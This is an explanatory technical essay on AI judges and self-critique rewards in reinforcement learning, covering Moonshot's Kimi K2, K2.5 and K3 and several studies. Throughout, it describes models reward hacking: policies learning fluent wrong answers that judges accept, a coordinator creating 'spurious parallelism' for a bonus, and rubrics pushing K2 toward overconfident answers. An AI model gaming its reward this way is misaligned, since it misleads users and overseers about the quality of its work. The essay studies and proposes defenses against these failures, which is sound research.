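Moonshot made three additions to the algorithm for K2. The first caps the number of tokens in an answer, with a different limit for each type of task. During training, answers that exceed the limit are cut off and penalized. Moonshot was mainly concerned with the cost of running the model, but the cap also limits how much the model can raise a judge's score by writing longer answers, which is a common problem.

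The second addition is a loss term that trains the policy on hand-picked, high-quality examples. Moonshot uses it to prevent the model from forgetting good material or overfitting to its training tasks. It may also discourage the policy from moving toward strange answers that the critic overrates.

For tasks such as creative writing, sampling becomes less random as training goes on. Early on, the critic compares a wide variety of stories. Later the stories probably resemble each other more, which makes them harder to rank and means the critic's inconsistencies affect the ranking more.

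### Retraining the critic on checked results

While the policy trains, Moonshot continually updates the critic with rollouts from the checkable prompts. Moonshot's theory is that the critic learns about objective performance from these rollouts and applies what it learns to answers that no program can check. The updates should also help the critic keep up with the policy. Zhou's frozen judge accepted more wrong maths answers after a round of training than before it. A critic that regularly sees the current policy's wrong answers, marked as wrong, has a chance to learn the new ways they mislead.

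In K2, however, improving the critic's judgment on maths problems has no direct use, because a program already supplies the reward for those problems. The updates are valuable only if they also improve the critic's rankings of open-ended answers. Moonshot calls this transfer learning and treats it as achieved, but the report contains no measurement of the critic's accuracy on either kind of task.

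Transfer is more plausible for some open-ended prompts than for others. An explanation of how mortgage interest works can be worded in many ways, but its claims and calculations are right or wrong. A critic that has learned to mark down fluent but false derivations might well rank such explanations more accurately. The story about the sisters contains few claims of that kind. Training on maths might make the critic better at detecting that a character knows something she hasn't been told yet, but it's hard to see how it would improve the critic's judgments of dialogue. An average over all general prompts could hide this difference.

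Moonshot does not publish the critic's loss function or how often it updates the critic, and both would affect how well the process works. "Continuously" could mean after every policy update or at much longer intervals. Longer intervals would give the policy more time to learn to produce answers that the current critic overrates.

It is also unclear whether the actor and critic share weights at each step. Moonshot writes that K2 judges its own outputs, which would fit either one network with two prompts or two copies that start out identical. Moonshot's description of the training hardware is weak evidence for sharing, because it mentions only one model, whose weights move between the system that generates answers and the system that trains on them.

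With shared weights, every change to the policy also changes the critic, including changes that result from the critic's own rankings. Updates based on checkable outcomes would have to correct any errors this feedback introduces. Zhu and colleagues found that such feedback was harmful only when the initial labels contained many errors. With separate weights, only the checkable updates would change the critic, but Moonshot would have to train and store two models with a trillion parameters each.

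The most important omission is a comparison with a critic that doesn't receive the updates. Moonshot made such comparisons for other parts of K2. It trained two small models, one with a technique for stabilizing the optimizer and one without. It also showed that rewriting training texts ten times, instead of repeating the originals, raised accuracy on a test of factual questions from 23.76% to 28.94%. To test the critic in a similar way, Moonshot could freeze it after fine-tuning in one run, update it in another, and have people compare the resulting open-ended answers. Without such a test, nobody outside Moonshot can tell whether the updates helped, did harm or made no difference.

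### A possible form of the critic update

The following is a reconstruction, since Moonshot hasn't published its own procedure. The training system takes two of the policy's answers to the same checkable prompt, one that passed the check and one that failed. It shows both to the critic in random order, without the results, and asks for a written comparison that ends in a choice. The critic's reward is

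*r*_critic = 1 if it chooses the passing answer, and 0 otherwise

Suppose one answer to the rectangle problem ends in 144 and another in 150. The critic writes four comparisons, and three of them correctly choose 144. Those three get a reward of 1 and the fourth gets 0, so the average is 0.75. The correct comparisons are 0.25 above the average and the wrong one is 0.75 below. The objective that trains the policy can then train the critic too, by making the reasoning in the three correct comparisons more likely and that in the fourth less likely.

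Such pairs would be plentiful. A group of eight answers, two of them correct, contains 12 pairs of a passing and a failing answer. A group whose answers all pass or all fail contains none, so Moonshot's preference for moderately difficult problems would help here too.

The critic could learn from these pairs to prefer shorter and tidier answers without checking any maths, because the label only identifies the answer that passed. Training cuts off answers that exceed the token limit, and an answer cut off in the middle of a calculation will usually fail, so this preference could work fairly well on the pairs. If the critic applied the same preference to stories, the checkable updates would have made its judgment worse. Pairing complete answers of similar length would reduce the problem.

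Another weakness is that the critic would be trained only on pairs with one right answer and one wrong one. In open-ended work, it often has to choose between two acceptable answers, and pass-or-fail results don't show it how to do that. A critic trained this way might even learn to look for a decisive error in every comparison, and to exaggerate small flaws when it can't find one.

### K2's results in July 2025

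K2 did very well on open-ended tests when Moonshot released it. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a test in which an AI judge compares each model's answers with a baseline's, K2 won 85.0% of comparisons, the highest share among the models Moonshot compared. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second with 72.8%, and Claude Opus 4 won 68.5%. On difficult general prompts, K2 won 54.5%, while Claude Opus 4 won 59.7%.

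Human users liked K2 as well. On July 17, 2025, it ranked fifth overall on the LMArena leaderboard and first among open models, based on more than 3,000 blind votes. In a private Chinese-language test based on real users' questions, K2 beat ChatGPT-4o-latest in 65.4% of comparisons and lost in 17.0%.

The self-critique reward can't be credited with any particular share of this success, because K2 also differed from its competitors in its pre-training data, size, optimizer, fine-tuning examples and much else. Its preference data might have produced good writing without any later updates to the critic. Even a large improvement from reinforcement learning as a whole would not show how much came from the rubrics and how much from the token limits or the hand-picked examples.

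The results are also weak evidence about drift, because a test of the finished model can't show whether the critic's scores and the quality of the answers diverged during training. Checking for drift would require saving the model at several points in training and comparing the critic's rankings with those of independent readers each time. Arena-Hard's judge is a language model, so it may share some of the critic's biases. LMArena avoids this problem by using human votes, but people may prefer an answer that is wrong.

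### A preference for confident answers

Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favor answers that sound confident even when the matter is uncertain. The Clarity and Relevance rubric rewards a single, definite answer when the user asks for a recommendation. Moonshot also says the prescriptive rules forbid disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". Neither of the two published rules mentions hedging, so either the working versions are longer or the critic applies the ban on self-justification more broadly than its wording suggests.

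Suppose a user asks which of two medicines is better for a condition, and the evidence is mixed. One answer recommends the first medicine without qualification. The other also prefers the first but says the trials were small and the result could change. The second answer is more accurate, yet the critic may rank it lower under these rubrics. Moonshot acknowledges that K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty as a result, but doesn't measure how often this happens. It suggests that later rubrics could treat uncertainty in more detail.

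The checkable updates probably do little to correct this. They could train the critic to reject a confident answer that it can recognize as wrong. But a maths answer of 144 passes whether the policy states it flatly or adds that it may have misread the question, so the check doesn't train the critic to favor honest expressions of doubt, which the rubrics encourage it to penalize.

This bias leads to reward drift if the policy gradually drops justified caution, because its rewards then rise while its answers reflect what is known less accurately.

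### Checks and judges together in K2.5

Moonshot's next major report, *Kimi K2.5* (February 2026), describes a model that also works with images and video. Moonshot uses fixed rules to reward tasks with verifiable solutions. For general tasks, it uses generative reward models, judges that write out an evaluation before giving a score or preference. The K2 critic mainly judged conversational answers and writing, while the K2.5 judges also assess coding agents, search agents and agents that produce finished items for the user.

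Moonshot applies the judges "on top of verified reward signals". In K2, checkable results trained the critic, which then supplied rewards for other prompts. In K2.5, a single trajectory can apparently receive both a verified reward and a judge's score. For example, two programs might pass the same tests, but the judge might give a higher score to the one that follows the user's instructions more closely. The judges also score whether an answer has the right amount of detail and whether what an agent makes looks good.

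The wording doesn't specify how Moonshot combines the two scores. If it adds them, a program that fails its tests could recover some of the lost reward through a high score from the judge, which couldn't happen if the judge only compares programs that have passed. It's also unclear whether K2.5 still uses checkable results to continually retrain its judges, as K2 did, because the description of those judges doesn't repeat that claim.

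Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task to make reward hacking harder. A trick that exploits the wording of one rubric may fail under another, which is an advantage over a single fixed list. The protection is weaker against faults in the judge itself. If the judging model ranks long answers too highly, it may do so under every rubric.

K2.5 is also Moonshot's clearest published example of learning in one area improving results in another. After reinforcement learning on visual tasks with outcome-based rewards, the model's scores on text-only tests rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro and from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond. This makes transfer in general more plausible, but it doesn't show the kind of transfer the K2 critic needs, because the policy improved rather than a judge, and both tests have answer keys.

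Some of K2.5's other rewards show that fixed rules can be hacked too. Moonshot trained a coordinating agent that can divide work among several subagents, and gave it a bonus for creating subagents to discourage it from doing everything itself. A coordinator can exploit this bonus by creating many subagents without dividing the task usefully, which Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism". Moonshot therefore added a bonus for subtasks that the subagents finish, and reduced both bonuses to zero during training so that only success on the whole task counted in the end.

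When training K2.5, the successor to Kimi K2, Moonshot also used K2 to verify answers to artificial visual puzzles, so K2's judgment was part of the reward on those tasks. This is less circular than having K2.5 grade itself, but K2.5 can still learn to exploit K2's errors.

### Specialists in K3

Kimi K3 followed in July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), highlights reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. According to arxiviq's review of the report, Moonshot trained specialized policies for these domains at three effort levels, then distilled them into one model. During distillation, the final model produces its own answers and receives a capped reward that depends on the relevant specialist's policy.

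Distillation changes how a judge's errors could reach the finished model. Suppose an AI judge helped train the specialist for general tasks, and the specialist learned a habit the judge overrated, such as sounding too certain. The final model would then be rewarded for copying that habit, even though the judge takes no part in the distillation. The cap limits how much any one reward counts, whether the reward is for a bad habit or a useful skill.

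Training separate specialists could also make it harder to retrain a critic. K2 was trained on checkable and open-ended prompts in one run, so fresh maths and coding rollouts were always available for updating the critic that ranked its stories. A specialist trained only on general tasks might not produce such rollouts, so Moonshot would have to take them from another specialist that behaves differently and makes different mistakes. Moonshot doesn't say in the K3 report's abstract or the launch post whether it still retrains a critic this way.

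In its launch post for K3, Moonshot acknowledges that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when the user's intentions are unclear (Kimi, 2026). This resembles the excessive certainty that K2's rubrics may encourage, but Moonshot attributes it to K3's training on long and difficult tasks. Moonshot also acknowledges that K3 is noticeably less pleasant to use than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, despite beating one or both of them on several tests of coding and agent work.

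## How training against a reference-free judge separates score from truth

Moonshot has not shown how Kimi K2's critic would have behaved if it had not been updated using checked results. The closest evidence comes from Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026), in which language models train on their own judgments of school maths answers. Zhou hid the answer key from both the policy and the judge, and used it only to measure how far the judge's scores departed from the truth.

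### How large the gap can get

Two rates describe a judge that either accepts or rejects each answer. The true-positive rate *T* is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate *F* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the policy gets a share *a* of the questions right, the judge's pass rate, meaning the share of all answers it accepts, is

*P* = *aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*

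Before training, Zhou's main policy had an accuracy of 20.9%. The judge accepted 96.4% of correct answers (its true-positive rate) and 65.1% of wrong ones (its false-positive rate). The pass rate was therefore 71.6%, with 20.1 percentage points from correct answers and 51.5 from wrong ones, so more than 70% of the accepted answers were wrong.

Subtracting accuracy from the pass rate gives the judge–truth gap:

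*P* − *a* = (1 − *a*)*F* − *a*(1 − *T*)

The first term is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are correct but rejected. *F* can't exceed 1 and the second term can't be negative, so the gap can't exceed 1 − *a*. The gap reaches that ceiling only if the judge accepts every answer. Zhou's judge started with a gap of 0.507 and a ceiling of 0.791.

The ceiling follows from the definitions, so a gap below it isn't evidence for any theory about judges. It does show where a large gap is possible. A policy that is right 95% of the time can't produce a gap above 0.05, even if the judge accepts every one of its mistakes, while a policy that is right 20% of the time can produce a gap as large as 0.8. A gap of zero doesn't mean the judge is accurate, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers can cancel out.

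*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to correct a judge's pass rate for its known errors. Solving the first equation for accuracy gives

*a* = (*P* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

With Zhou's starting figures, this comes to 0.065/0.313, or about 0.21, which is right. The correction works as long as *T* and *F* stay at their measured values.

### Training with a hidden answer key

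The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, was both policy and judge. Zhou switched off its reasoning mode and told it to return only a final answer and a trace of its working in a fixed format. The model solves about 93% of the test questions when it can work through them before answering. The starting accuracy of 21% therefore results from the setup, which gives the judge many wrong answers to assess.

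In each iteration, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions, and the judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, accepting those that scored 0.5 or more. Zhou then paired an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question. A question produced no pair if the judge accepted all four answers or rejected all four. Zhou trained the policy on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one and, unlike GRPO, doesn't compute group averages.

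Zhou prompted the judge to act as a strict grader, solve the problem independently, and not trust any instructions inside the answer. The judge had at most 256 tokens to do this.

To audit the process, a program checked the policy's final answers to 1,319 separate test questions against the answer key. Neither the policy nor the judge ever saw the key, and training did not use it. The audit compared answers written before training with those written in the second iteration.

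Over three runs, the pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. The gap between them grew from 0.507 to about 0.74, close to the maximum of about 0.80 possible at that accuracy. With only a fifth of the answers correct, the judge must have accepted at least 92% of the wrong ones to reach the final pass rate.

The change also makes the old correction useless. A developer who measured the judge's error rates before training and applied the formula afterwards would estimate accuracy at (0.938 − 0.651)/0.313, or 92%, when the real figure was about 20%. The developer therefore has to measure the error rates again on the policy's current answers as the policy trains.

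As a control, Zhou ran the same procedure with exact match as the reward. Accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's pass rate showed no inflation, so making pairs and training on them doesn't by itself cause the inflation. Since even a perfect reward improved this policy only slightly, training on the judge's reward may have given up only a few points of accuracy. But it also made the judge's score rise sharply while accuracy stayed flat.

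Zhou repeated the experiment with four sizes of Qwen3, each judging itself. These figures come from 128 test questions, which were slightly easier than the full set:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Pass rate after | Gap after | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 18.0% | 15.9% | 79.4% | 63.5 points | 84.1 points |
| 4B | 30.5% | 29.9% | 90.9% | 60.9 points | 70.1 points |
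| 8B | 32.0% | 33.1% | 95.1% | 62.0 points | 66.9 points |
| 14B | 42.2% | 39.1% | 92.2% | 53.1 points | 60.9 points |

The largest model had the smallest gap, mainly because it got more questions right. Its judge was no stricter, and the gap still reached 87% of the possible maximum, compared with 76% for the smallest model.

### Why a panel of judges did not help

The 4B policy seems to have learned more than the quirks of one judge, since judges that had played no part in its training also accepted many of its wrong answers. In Zhou's tests, a Llama judge accepted 48% of the wrong answers from before training and 57% of those from after it, while a Gemma judge accepted 76% and 92%. A larger Qwen judge, with 14 billion parameters, accepted 77% of the wrong answers from after training.

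Zhou then combined judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families into a panel that accepted an answer only if all three did. The panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run, and an average of 65% over three runs. In the 55% run, the strictest judge alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two lowered the rate by only two percentage points. If the three had made independent mistakes, the panel would have accepted 47%. Some of this agreement arose during training. Of 255 wrong answers that all three newly accepted, 117 came from cases in which none of them had accepted an answer before.

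Panels of language models have the same weakness in ordinary evaluation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on language-inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The panel did not meaningfully beat its best single member when scored against 100 human labels per item. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are accurate or come from the same developer. Replacing a panel's weak members with stronger ones could therefore make its votes less independent.

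Using the panel as the reward led the judges to accept more wrong answers. Before training, the panel accepted 41% of the policy's wrong answers, compared with 65% for the single judge. After the policy had trained against it, the panel accepted 73%, and the difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates fell from 0.357 to 0.061. The share accepted by the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. The policy's accuracy did not change. Training against one judge may also satisfy others by chance, but the panel rewards the policy only for satisfying all its judges at once.

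Training against a judge from a different model family was less harmful but still left a large gap, about 0.40 with a Qwen policy and a Llama judge.

### Making the judge answer first

The judge model can solve 93% of these problems, yet it accepts nearly every wrong answer to them. Zhou attributes this to anchoring, meaning that once the judge sees an answer, it assesses whether that answer looks plausible instead of solving the problem itself. More forceful instructions barely helped. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer and reject the given one if unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on the 128-question subset.

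Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The judge could still see the policy's answer throughout. Its false-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012, and its own answers were right 97% of the time. The same change raised the difference between a Llama judge's true-positive and false-positive rates from 0.08 to 0.91.

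In the rectangle problem, an ordinary judge has to find the flaw in a tidy derivation that ends in 150. If the judge has already written 144, it only has to compare the two answers, so the quality of the prose no longer matters much.

A judge that answers independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those questions, which was about 7% here. It will usually be lower, because two wrong answers to a maths problem often differ. The judge that Zhou told to recompute accepted wrong answers at ten times this limit, so it can't have been judging independently.

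Seeing the policy's answer could still influence what the judge writes. Zhou's strictest version prevents this by having the judge solve the problem without seeing that answer, and then comparing the two answers. On the full test set, this version accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones, before and after the policy trained against the ordinary judge.

Having the judge solve the problem first works only if the judge can do the task. Zhou tested this on 120 recent programming problems, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write 16 programs for each. Each judge picked its preferred program, and hidden unit tests checked whether it worked. Solving the problem first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which got most of its own solutions wrong. The gap for a 14-billion-parameter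 judge was 0.225, about the same as for the 8-billion one.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found a similar threshold when they gave 11 judges their own answers as references. On MMLU Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, this beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for models that could answer more than about half the questions correctly themselves. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to vary between datasets, and they warn that a judge whose own answer is wrong may reject a correct one. Without the references, all 11 judges overestimated the share of correct answers, by averages of 11 to 22 percentage points.

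This threshold limits the method's usefulness as a substitute for checkable outcomes. A judge that solves a task reliably can write an answer key, so a developer with such a judge has less need for judged rewards. The method also doesn't help with the story about the two sisters. If the judge wrote its own version first, the policy's story wouldn't match it, and the mismatch wouldn't show which was better. Zhou suggests that for open-ended work a judge might commit to a rubric or to executable tests before seeing the answer, but has not tried it.

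### Using the independent verdict as the reward

A judge that can detect bad answers after training may still fail when a policy trains to get them accepted. Zhou therefore reran the self-training loop, this time using verdicts from the judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer as the reward. Over three runs, this judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers on the 128-question subset. The ordinary judge's false-positive rate on the same subset had risen from 65% to 89%.

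Accuracy stayed about the same, so the new reward kept the gap from growing but did not make the policy better at maths. Training of this kind can only favor some of the answers a policy already produces, and the control with the real answer key had gained only three points.

This evidence is still weak in two ways, because the runs were short and the guarantee depends on the policy and the judge making different mistakes. When both are versions of one model, a policy that trained for much longer might learn which wrong answers the judge tends to reach on its own. Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would loosen the limit on false positives.

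In a repeat of the experiment with Gemma, the better judge could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had 256. Some of the better judge's advantage there may come from the extra computation, and a comparison with equal token limits would show how much.

### Where the gap appeared and where it didn't

Zhou found only small gaps where the policy's accuracy was high, as the formula requires. The main result therefore applies when the policy is usually wrong and wrong answers can look right. Most of the evidence comes from grade-school maths, but Zhou reports that judges also favor plausible answers over correct ones on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

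Problem difficulty seems to matter even when the judge has a reference answer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model against such judges. The model exploited them on hard maths problems, where its initial accuracy was 17%, but not on easy ones, where it was 76%. On a hard problem, a trick that the judge accepts may earn the only reward in its group of sampled answers, and therefore a large advantage.

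The repeat with Gemma-3-12B, which again judged itself, shows that chance matters too. Five runs differed only in their random seeds. In three of them, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy stayed at about 24%. In the other two, the pass rate fell slightly. The share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44% in the three inflated runs, compared with 12% and 23% in the others, so longer answers may be a useful warning sign. Because results varied this much between seeds, a single run without inflation is weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

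All three Gemma runs with the independent verdict showed no inflation, but one of those seeds had also stayed clean under the ordinary reward. The false-positive rate is better evidence. It stayed at about 0.5% with the independent verdict, whereas the ordinary Gemma judge accepted 54% of wrong answers even before training.

Zhou's programming experiment extends the finding beyond arithmetic and suppressed reasoning. The model could reason at length before writing its programs, and the experiment involved no training. When the model chose the program it judged best out of 16, instead of taking the first, the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.588, while the share of programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A judge's preference for plausible mistakes can therefore widen the gap through selection alone.

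### A test with separate judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, provides the closest independent test. The experiments again used GSM8K, but with GRPO in place of preference pairs, and with judges that were separate from the policy and frozen throughout. The policies, Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, wrote out full solutions. The table compares the same 200 test questions before training and after 150 steps:

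| Judge | Policy | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 35 → 91 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 24 → 66 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 14 → 25 |
| Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 5 → 17 |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 27 → 58 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 26 → 73 |

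The wrong answers were mostly ordinary, fluent solutions. In one, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, and the policy gives the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted this solution.

Rewarding the 1.5-billion-parameter policy for correct answers, with the same training recipe, raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so its flat accuracy under the judges was due to the reward. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points when rewarded for correct answers, which is within the margin of error, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the judges. The judges may still have caused the collapses in its accuracy.

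Within each model family, the policy fooled the larger judge less thoroughly, but across families, size predicted this poorly. Wang also found less transfer between judges than Zhou did. Wrong answers that had come to fool the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, and those that had come to fool the two larger Qwen judges fooled it only partly. A weak judge may have more faults of its own for a policy to find, besides those it shares with other models.

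The drift in these experiments comes from policies learning to produce answers that a judge overrates. Wang's judges never changed, Zhou kept the judge frozen in parts of the analysis, and the outside judges that accepted more of the 4B policy's answers had fixed weights. If a model judges itself while its weights change, its standards might also shift, but such a shift isn't needed to explain these results.

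These runs also don't show the curve that Gao and colleagues measured, in which true quality rises before it falls. Wang makes this distinction explicitly, describing a policy that exploits false positives the judge had from the first step. Accuracy on the training samples rose early in 11 of 12 combinations of policy and judge, which could easily be mistaken for learning. In the four combinations Wang examined, most of the rise came from the policy's random samples moving closer to the answer that was already its first choice. Stopping early preserves a real gain on the curve from Gao and colleagues, but these runs had little or no gain to preserve.

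### Errors that do little harm, and errors the gap misses

Training against an inaccurate judge doesn't always make a policy worse. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain access-control decisions, a task for which a program can calculate exactly which reasons matter. One imperfect scorer gave full credit to explanations padded with irrelevant reasons. The policy learned to pad, and its score from that scorer reached 0.94 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against an AI judge did no harm, because the judge's errors mostly didn't change how the explanations ranked.

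The type of task affects how far a judge's mistakes spread. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". On the training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, because the policy had mostly memorized individual wrong answers. But Zhou's gap appeared on questions the policy had not trained on. The results probably differ because a wrong fact about one country is no use for a question about another, whereas a persuasive way of setting out a calculation works for any word problem. Yue and Vance did find that style spreads. When a grader rewarded long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

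Yue and Vance also show how a judge can do harm even when the judge–truth gap starts at zero. They set some judges to accept exactly as many of the untrained policy's answers as the answer key did. But two of the four judges tended to doubt correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training with each of these judges, a Llama policy said "I don't know" for 42% and 38% of the capitals it had previously known. A stricter setting raised this to 98% for one judge, and a majority vote of five judges produced much the same loss. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the policy gave most of the capitals correctly, so it had not forgotten them. An audit that only compares the pass rate with accuracy would miss this fault, so audits should also count wrongly rejected answers and sort them by type of question.

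Zhou's judge used no rubric and gave a single score for whether the final answer was correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable verifiers, concludes that rubric judges also err mainly by accepting too much, so the same pressure probably exists when training against them. It may be weaker where a criterion contains the answer, as the bicarbonate dose criterion does.

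## Other experiments in which models reward themselves

In Zhou's experiments, a model trained on its own verdicts raised its pass rate but learned almost no maths. Other groups have trained models on self-assigned rewards and seen large, real gains, at least for a while. Differences in the task, the kind of reward, the length of training and how the researchers checked the result explain much of the disagreement.

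### Two early results

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The model then scored its own answers to new prompts out of 5, for qualities such as relevance and clarity. Like Zhou's policy, it trained with DPO, using pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. After two rounds and about 11,000 pairs, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, but it did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning.

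GPT-4 decided those wins. Yuan and colleagues also compared the model's judgments with human rankings of answers that people had written, and the agreement improved with training. But a model can get better at ranking human answers while increasingly overrating its own, so this test could not have detected the kind of drift that Zhou found.

Scores can inflate even when no weights change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 23 college application essays five times, using scores and comments from a second copy of itself. Three human readers graded each version under the same rubric. The second copy's scores climbed well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped improving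 after one rewrite or later fell. The inflation was milder with GPT-4.

The shared conversation seems to have caused much of this. A copy of GPT-3.5 that was given each essay without the earlier drafts and comments scored it close to how humans did. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the writer and the judge received different amounts of the history.

### Votes in place of verdicts

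A model can also reward itself without writing verdicts. It answers a question many times, treats the most common final answer as correct, and rewards every rollout that gives that answer.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 answers to each of 16 problems per step, and measured its accuracy on three sets of competition problems. When the model trained on MATH, a set of 12,000 fairly easy problems, voting worked about as well as an answer key. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy roughly doubled, peaked between steps 400 and 600, before the model had seen every problem once, and then collapsed. The model wrote near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which made the votes unanimous and the reward as high as possible. Accuracy also collapsed when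 the model trained on MATH for more than two passes through the data.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what voting does to a single question. If *p* is the share of answers that match the majority, an update that fully optimizes the reward changes it to

*p*′ = *p*·e^(1/β) / (*p*·e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous policy. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to the rectangle problem are 150 and the rest are 144. With β = 1, the share of 150s rises to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Real updates go only part of the way each time, but they go in the same direction as long as the majority answer stays the same. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof. In line with this, when He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding its confidence,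 its preferred answer switched between right and wrong in only three cases.

He et al. then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with each of five rewards, which were majority voting and four based on the model's confidence in its own text. With all five, accuracy on competition problems rose and later fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps. One confidence reward pushed the model toward very short answers, because multiplying the probabilities of fewer tokens gives a higher product. Two others led the model to repeat itself.

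Models that started out better trained for longer without collapsing. Under voting, the rewards of the Llama-3.1-8B base model no longer tracked correctness by step 40, and those of Qwen2.5-1.5B no longer did by step 200. Another 1.5B model, already trained on reasoning examples, kept its rewards more than 80% accurate throughout. Among the models in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a maths specialist, remained stable through prolonged training with voting. The difficulty of the problems also matters, because models start out better on easier ones. Shafayat and colleagues selected the third of the DAPO problems on which the untrained model's answers agreed most, which requires no answer key, and trained on them for three passes without a collapse.

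Very small training sets also prevented collapse. In experiments by He and colleagues, runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs on 512 or more did not. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set the model soon gives the same answer every time it tries a problem, so the rewards are all the same and it has nothing to learn from. Stability in such a run isn't evidence that the reward would remain reliable on a steady supply of new problems.

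A collapse can also be hard to detect with tests outside the training task. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model that had collapsed on maths under majority voting did about as well as before on two coding tests and on MMLU-Pro. The fault was probably confined to the final answer, where the model had learned to give the same wrong value each time. Models that collapsed under confidence rewards got worse on the other tests too.

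### Why wrong votes can still help

Models trained by voting also improve on problems they haven't trained on, which is odd if voting only strengthens the majority answer. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to training, which pools many problems into each update. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote on the rectangle problem therefore does little harm unless wrong votes on other problems push the model in the same direction.

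They tested this by corrupting correct labels in two ways. If each label flips at random with probability ε, the expected update is

(1 − 2ε)·*G*

where *G* is the update from the correct labels. At ε = 0.3, the update shrinks to 40% of its size but keeps its direction. Random errors partly cancel, so over 256 problems they add up to something like 16 times a typical error, while a push shared by all the problems adds up to 256 times its size.

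For the second kind of error, they rewarded the shortest wrong answers and penalized the longest right ones. They compared directions using the cosine, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated:

| Source of the labels (Qwen3-1.7B-Base) | Share of rewards that were wrong | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
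| Flips chosen by length | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| Flips chosen by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Flips chosen by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

(The value of 1.01 reflects sampling error in the estimate.)

An AI judge's mistakes, such as giving tidy working too much credit, are probably more like the length rule than the random flips. An off-the-shelf reward model in the same test had a cosine of 0.98, so its first update was nearly right. But a small error that is always in the same direction can build up over hundreds of steps.

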